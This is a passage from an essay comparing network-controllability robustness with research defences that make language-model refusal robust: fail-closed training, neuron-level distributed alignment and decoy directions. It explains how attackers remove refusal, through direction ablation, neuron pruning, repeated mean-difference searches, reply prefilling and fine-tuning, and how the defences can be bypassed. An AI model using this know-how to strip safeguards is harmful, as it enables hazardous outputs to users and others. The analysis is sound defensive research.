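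Without failures, the network is controllable only if an input acts on at least one node in the support of every left eigenvector (the nodes where the eigenvector is nonzero). Pequito and colleagues prove that, if the eigenvalues are all different and each actuator acts on a single node, the network stays controllable after any s actuators fail only if at least s + 1 actuators act on nodes in each support.

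In the three-node network with memory, the supports are {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. One actuator on the hub controls the network, but tolerating the loss of an actuator requires two independent ones on the hub. Actuators on one or both leaves can't serve as backups, because if the hub's only actuator fails, no input reaches the hub.

Duplicating the smallest working set is always safe but can use more actuators than needed. Suppose the supports are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Actuators on nodes 1 and 2 control the network, so duplicating them takes four actuators. One actuator on each of the three nodes covers every support twice, so three are enough. Finding the fewest is NP-hard in general, though greedy selection again stays within a factor of about log n of the minimum.

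### Losing nodes

A network can lose nodes as well as actuators. In *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability*, Lou, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed nodes one at a time and, after each removal, divided the number of driver nodes by the number of nodes left. For networks of four to six nodes, they tried every order of removal (720 for six nodes). In the most robust networks, all nodes had nearly the same number of incoming links and nearly the same number of outgoing links. Rearranging the links of larger networks towards this pattern also made them more robust.

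Uneven networks depend more on particular nodes. Lou, Wang and Chen (2020), in *A Framework of Hierarchical Attacks to Network Controllability*, give the example of a hub with five neighbours, which needs four drivers, or nodes that receive their own input. Removing the hub leaves five unconnected nodes that must all be drivers, so the share of drivers rises from 67% to 100%. They call a node critical if removing it raises the number of drivers. The set of critical nodes changes as the attack proceeds, so an effective attacker has to recalculate it after each removal. They conclude that defenders should hide critical nodes and links.

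We can learn almost nothing about a transformer from its driver-node count, so these results don't measure how robust a model's safeguards are. But developers have tried the same two strategies on refusal, and attacks on language models also work better when the attacker searches again after each removal.

### Fail-closed training

In current models, removing one direction is usually enough to stop refusal. Coalson and Hong try to change this by repeating three steps ten times:

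1. Find a direction that makes the current model refuse harmless requests when added and comply with harmful ones when removed. The search starts from a difference of means and improves it by gradient descent.
2. Remove this direction and all the earlier ones, at every layer and token, whenever the model processes a harmful prompt.
3. With those directions missing, train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts. On 4,700 harmless prompts, leave the directions in place and penalise any departure from the original model's predictions.

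Removing overlapping directions one at a time may not remove them all. Suppose h = (1, 2, 3) and the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the first and then the second gives (−0.96, 0.72, 3), which still has a component along the first. Coalson and Hong replace the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing these leaves (0, 0, 3).

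The removals happen only during training, and the finished model runs normally. To test whether step 2 needs to remove every known direction, Coalson and Hong also trained a version of Llama 3 8B that removed only the latest direction in each round. They then removed all ten directions from each finished model. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 1% with the full method and from 0% to 97% with the variant. The variant had also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but its training had not stopped it from depending on the old ones.

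This comparison favours the full method, because its training had already taught the model to refuse with the known directions missing. A test that uses a new direction found in the finished model is harder to pass. Coalson and Hong ran this test on four models, finding the direction once with a difference of means and once with gradient descent. They also tested five models against six kinds of adversarial prompt. The table compares fail-closed training with three other defences. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations and trains it to refuse anyway. Embedding adversarial training disturbs the vectors of the input tokens instead. DeepRefusal removes a single refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training.

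| Defence | Attack success, adversarial prompts | Attack success, new direction removed | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 95.4% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 4.5% | 5.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 76.9% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 2.5% | 88.5% |

Fail-closed and latent adversarial training differ by less than half a percentage point on adversarial prompts, and the difference is not statistically significant. The case for redundancy is stronger when the attacker can change activations, because latent adversarial training then does much worse. Models with fail-closed training also refuse fewer harmless requests than models with the other defences.

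The defense is weaker in some cases than on average. In Gemma 2 9B, an attack that scrambles the wording of a request still succeeded 21.5% of the time, far below the 82% for the undefended model, but latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal both reduced the rate to zero. In Llama 3 8B, an attack that removed a new direction found by gradient descent succeeded 17% of the time. An attacker could then look for another direction, but Coalson and Hong do not report what happens when someone repeats the search on a finished model.

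The same scrambling attack seems to stop one version of Gemma 2 9B from refusing by weakening its refusal direction. This version, which had a simpler kind of refusal training, was as vulnerable to the attack as the original model, and the attack reduced activation along its refusal direction by 96%. That drop alone does not show that weakening the direction stops refusal, but when Coalson and Hong restored the activation while the model wrote its reply, attack success fell from 82% to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length left attack success at 80%.

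In the fail-closed version of Llama 3 8B, adversarial prompts weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, and no attack suppressed them all. The other five were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that a single direction can't capture. Ten rounds of training therefore may not produce ten working refusal paths, and the developer may be unable to locate some of those that work.

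### Spreading refusal over neurons

Distributed safety alignment, a method published in August 2026, spreads refusal over neurons instead of directions. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, first estimate how much the model's loss on refusals would rise if they set a neuron's activation to zero:

estimated rise = −(activation) × (gradient of the loss)

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 has an estimated rise of 0.6, so it supports refusal. The method averages this estimate over many harmful requests, counting only the rises, and switches off the 8,000 top-ranked neurons throughout training. At each step it also switches off a random 15% of the remaining activations, so that refusal doesn't come to depend on another small group of neurons. During this training, the model learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. As with fail-closed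 training, all neurons work normally in the finished model.

Liu found that gradient rankings can miss neurons that control a behaviour, so the 8,000 neurons may not include every one that matters. The random part of the method offers some protection because it doesn't depend on the ranking.

Xie and colleagues then used several methods to identify the neurons that seemed most important for refusal, and removed them. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests led to a harmful response under their most severe pruning attack. SafeNeuron is an earlier method that aims to preserve known safety neurons.

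| Model | Original | Standard safety training | SafeNeuron | Distributed safety alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 |
| Phi-4 14B | 273 | 128 | 69 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 |

After the same pruning, the protected Qwen2.5 7B still solved about 82% of school mathematics problems and answered every harmless prompt in the test, so the low numbers don't come from a broken model.

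Redundancy explains less of the improvement than the table suggests. Xie and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B with either no neurons switched off or only one of the two kinds of disruption, and these gave between 21 and 38 harmful responses. Most of the fall from 279 to 9 therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and harmless answers, and the disruptions account for the last dozen or more responses. They ran the competing methods with their published settings, without retuning them, so those settings may explain part of the gap between 183 and 9.

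A more serious limitation appeared when Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction instead of individual neurons. The protected Qwen2.5 7B gave 289 harmful responses, hardly fewer than the original model's 299. They call the method "competitive" against this attack, which is hard to accept when the attack succeeds 92% of the time on the protected Qwen model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the method reduced harmful responses from 133 to 17, so not every model has this weakness.

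Many neurons can write along the same direction. If five of them each contribute 2 and the model refuses when the total exceeds 5, the model still refuses if any two are removed. But projecting out the direction cancels all five contributions at once. Similarly, if the hub in the three-node network had five actuators on a single power supply, one fault could disable them all.

Spreading refusal over multiple directions also seems to make it more robust to the loss of neurons. Coalson and Hong pruned safety neurons from four ordinary models and measured how much accuracy each had lost by the time the attack success rate reached 85%. Three of them had lost less than 8%. The fail-closed models lost about 19% before reaching the same rate, but the attack success rate for the fail-closed Llama 3 8B was still 78% after the model had lost nearly a quarter of its accuracy. An attacker could still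 disable refusal in some fail-closed models, but doing so would make them less capable.

### Decoys for the attacker's search

A defence published in September 2026 hides the refusal direction but leaves refusal concentrated. Attackers usually find this direction by taking a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) exploits this by rewriting a few neurons that contribute little to the model, so that each one measures the refusal signal and writes along a decoy direction at right angles to the real one.

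If a is the neuron's reading of the refusal signal, its output is proportional to

a² × σ(βa)

where β is a constant and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With β = 1, a reading of 3 gives about 8.6 and a reading of 0.5 gives about 0.16. A reading six times as large therefore produces an output about 55 times as large, so the decoy is strong on harmful prompts and weak on most harmless ones.

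Suppose harmful prompts have 3 more units of refusal signal than harmless ones, and the decoy adds a difference of 30 units at right angles to that signal. The attacker's difference of means is then (3, 30), which has a cosine of about 0.1 with the refusal direction (1, 0). Removing the attacker's direction from a pure refusal signal of (3, 0) leaves about (2.97, −0.30), so 99% of the refusal signal remains.

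However, the same operation completely removes an activation of (3, 30), including its refusal signal. In this example, the defence works only if later layers add more refusal signal after the attack has removed the decoy. That may be why Muhamed and colleagues found that the decoys have to be placed at or before the layers that refusal depends on.

The defence also needs well-chosen decoy directions. Muhamed and colleagues simulate the attack on 256 prompts and adjust the directions until the attack changes the model's output as little as possible. In Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85% to 1.8%, whereas decoys in random directions left it at 72%. The rate was below 10% in all six model families they tested most thoroughly. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, because it doesn't retrain the rest of the model.

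An attacker may remove several directions at once, so the defender needs several strong decoys. If the squared strengths of the decoys can add up to at most B², k equal decoys can each have a strength of at most B/√k. With B = 30, the defender can have one decoy of strength 30 or four of strength 15. In one test, when the number of decoy groups went from one to four, the success rate fell from 5% to 2% for an attack that removed sixteen directions, but rose from 10% to 27% for an attack that removed only one.

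Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who computes a new difference of means after each removal, for up to eight rounds, as Lou and colleagues recommend to someone attacking a network. The attack success rate in Llama 3 8B reached 65%, so the decoys delayed the attacker but did not keep refusal hidden. The best of the trained defences in this test did only slightly better, at 58%. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) later cites the 65% as a limit of the decoy method, but the figure comes from this same experiment, not an independent one.

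The decoys did better against a public tool that automatically searches for weight changes to remove refusal, cutting its success rate from 89% to 18%, but one trained defence reduced it to about 1%. Attackers in the test also had little success searching for the rewritten neurons, because they relied on their own misleading estimate of the refusal direction.

All these tests assume that the attacker doesn't have the original model. An attacker who has it can ignore the defended version, or compare the two sets of weights to find the changes. Decoys are therefore best suited to a developer's first release. Muhamed and colleagues also recommend them to platforms that host other people's models, but a platform gains little from hiding the refusal direction in its own copy if the original is available elsewhere.

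### Hiding compared with spreading

No study has directly compared decoys with fail-closed training. Muhamed and colleagues did not include fail-closed training in their eight-round test, and Coalson and Hong did not test decoys. The two papers also use different prompts and different judges of harmfulness.

The results suggest that the two defenses have different strengths. Both papers tested Llama 3 8B with an automated attack that repeatedly rewords a harmful request. Decoys, combined with a correction for excessive refusal, cut the attack's success rate by about a third, from 55% to 36%. Fail-closed training cut it by more than nine tenths, from 18.5% to 1.5%. Decoys would be expected to help less here, because they work by corrupting an attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, and a prompt attack doesn't need that estimate.

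Decoys also protect refusal only until the attacker finds the original mechanism, which is then easy to disable if it is still concentrated. With redundancy, an attacker who finds one path still has to disable the others, and removing many of them is more likely to damage the model. But redundancy takes more training, while decoys take little enough effort to add to every new version of a model. A developer could use both, though neither paper reports the combination.

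Hiding control points also hinders developers and auditors, who often look for a refusal direction the same way attackers do. If a company builds on a model with decoys and steers it with a difference of means, it would mostly be adding the decoy. The vector might still be useful for detecting harmful requests, since the decoy is strongest on them, yet have little effect on refusal. The original developer can avoid this by keeping the direction it measured before adding the decoys, but it would have to tell others about that direction.

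Russinovich proposes a defence that assumes the attacker will remove refusal, and trains the model to give plausible but wrong answers to hazardous requests once that has happened. In the seven models that met his criteria, 51% to 90% of these answers contained a flaw serious enough to make them fail. Attackers could recover some correct content by comparing many answers. In one 14-billion-parameter model, combining 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for about 8% of the requests, and the attack recovered considerably more from some other models. The defence protects the information instead of hiding or spreading the control point, so these results are little evidence about whether refusal can be made robust.

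### What redundancy does about injection

Independent paths protect refusal from removal, but activating any one of them can trigger refusal. Coalson and Hong measured this by adding each of the ten directions from training to the activations of three fail-closed models and counting how often the models still complied with harmless requests.

| Model | Directions that cut compliance below 80% | Below 50% | Below 10% |
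|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Coalson and Hong rightly present these numbers as evidence of redundancy. In Llama 3 8B, that redundancy also gives someone with access to the activations at least three separate ways to make the model refuse nearly everything. Members of the public who run their own copy would have little reason to do this. But a tampered component inside a company's product could cause these refusals, as could a steering vector for an unrelated trait that happens to overlap with one of the directions.

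Suppose a model has n independent paths and refuses when at least k of them are active. An attacker has to block n − k + 1 paths to stop it refusing a harmful request, or activate k paths to make it refuse a harmless one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of paths, lowering k makes refusal harder to switch off but easier to switch on. With five paths and k = 3, for example, an attacker has to block three paths to prevent refusal or activate three to cause it.

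Fail-closed training aims for k = 1, which makes sense if complying with a harmful request is much worse than refusing a harmless one. But having several independent paths also gives a model more chances to refuse by mistake. If each of five paths wrongly triggers refusal on 2% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will do so on nearly 10%. Training on harmless examples limits these mistakes. When Coalson and Hong gave those examples no weight in training Gemma 2 2B, the model complied with 41% of harmless requests, compared with about 93% at the normal weight.

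An attacker can still push a model with spare paths to refusal towards compliance by another route. One such attack writes the first few words of the model's reply, so that the model seems to have agreed already. Its average success rate was 22% against fail-closed models, down from 50% against the originals, but it still succeeded 84% to 88% of the time against Llama 3 8B, the same model that kept refusing after losing all ten directions. That model's paths to refusal may be independent of one another but still all depend on the reply starting in the right way, and an attack on such a shared dependence can succeed however many spare paths there are.

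### Fine-tuning and the developer's own steering

Fine-tuning might also defeat redundancy, because gradient descent can weaken several paths at once. Suppose a model refuses if any of five paths exceeds 1, every path starts at 2 on harmful requests, and a training step lowers each path it affects by 0.1. If each step affects only the strongest path, stopping refusal takes about 50 steps. If each step affects all five, it takes 10, the same as for a model with one path. How much redundancy slows the damage could therefore depend on how many paths each step weakens.

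None of the three papers on protecting refusal provides the evidence needed to choose between these possibilities. Neither Coalson and Hong nor Xie and colleagues report a fine-tuning attack on their finished models, and Muhamed and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. Russinovich reviews earlier work and finds that fine-tuning is the dominant attack in benchmark comparisons, and that existing defences get weaker when attackers vary their methods.

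A developer could combine redundancy with a penalty that protects refusal directions during fine-tuning, like the one Asif and Amiri tested. The penalty would have to cover every path, which would leave the model less freedom to learn its new task. It also couldn't cover the nonlinear mechanisms that Coalson and Hong suspect they created, because the developer has to know which directions to protect.

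Redundancy should affect the developer's own steering in the same uneven way as it affects attacks. Making the model refuse more would be easy, because any of several directions would work, but it would be harder to make it refuse less, for instance when it turns down too many harmless medical questions. Weakening one path would have little effect if the others still respond, so the developer might have to retrain the model to correct a fault that one steering vector could have fixed without the redundancy. Neither Coalson and Hong nor Xie and colleagues report whether a developer can still reduce unnecessary refusals by steering.

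There is some evidence that developers can still adjust a model protected by decoys. With the decoys, Llama 3 8B complied with 92% of harmless requests that sound harmful, down from 95%. Muhamed and colleagues then estimated a direction from harmless prompts that the model had refused and removed it from the weights. Compliance rose to 99%, and the success rate of the standard attack fell from 1.8% to 1.0%, though the automated tool's rose from 18% to 22%. The edit reduced unnecessary refusals without weakening the defence much, probably because refusal was still concentrated enough for a single edit to change it.
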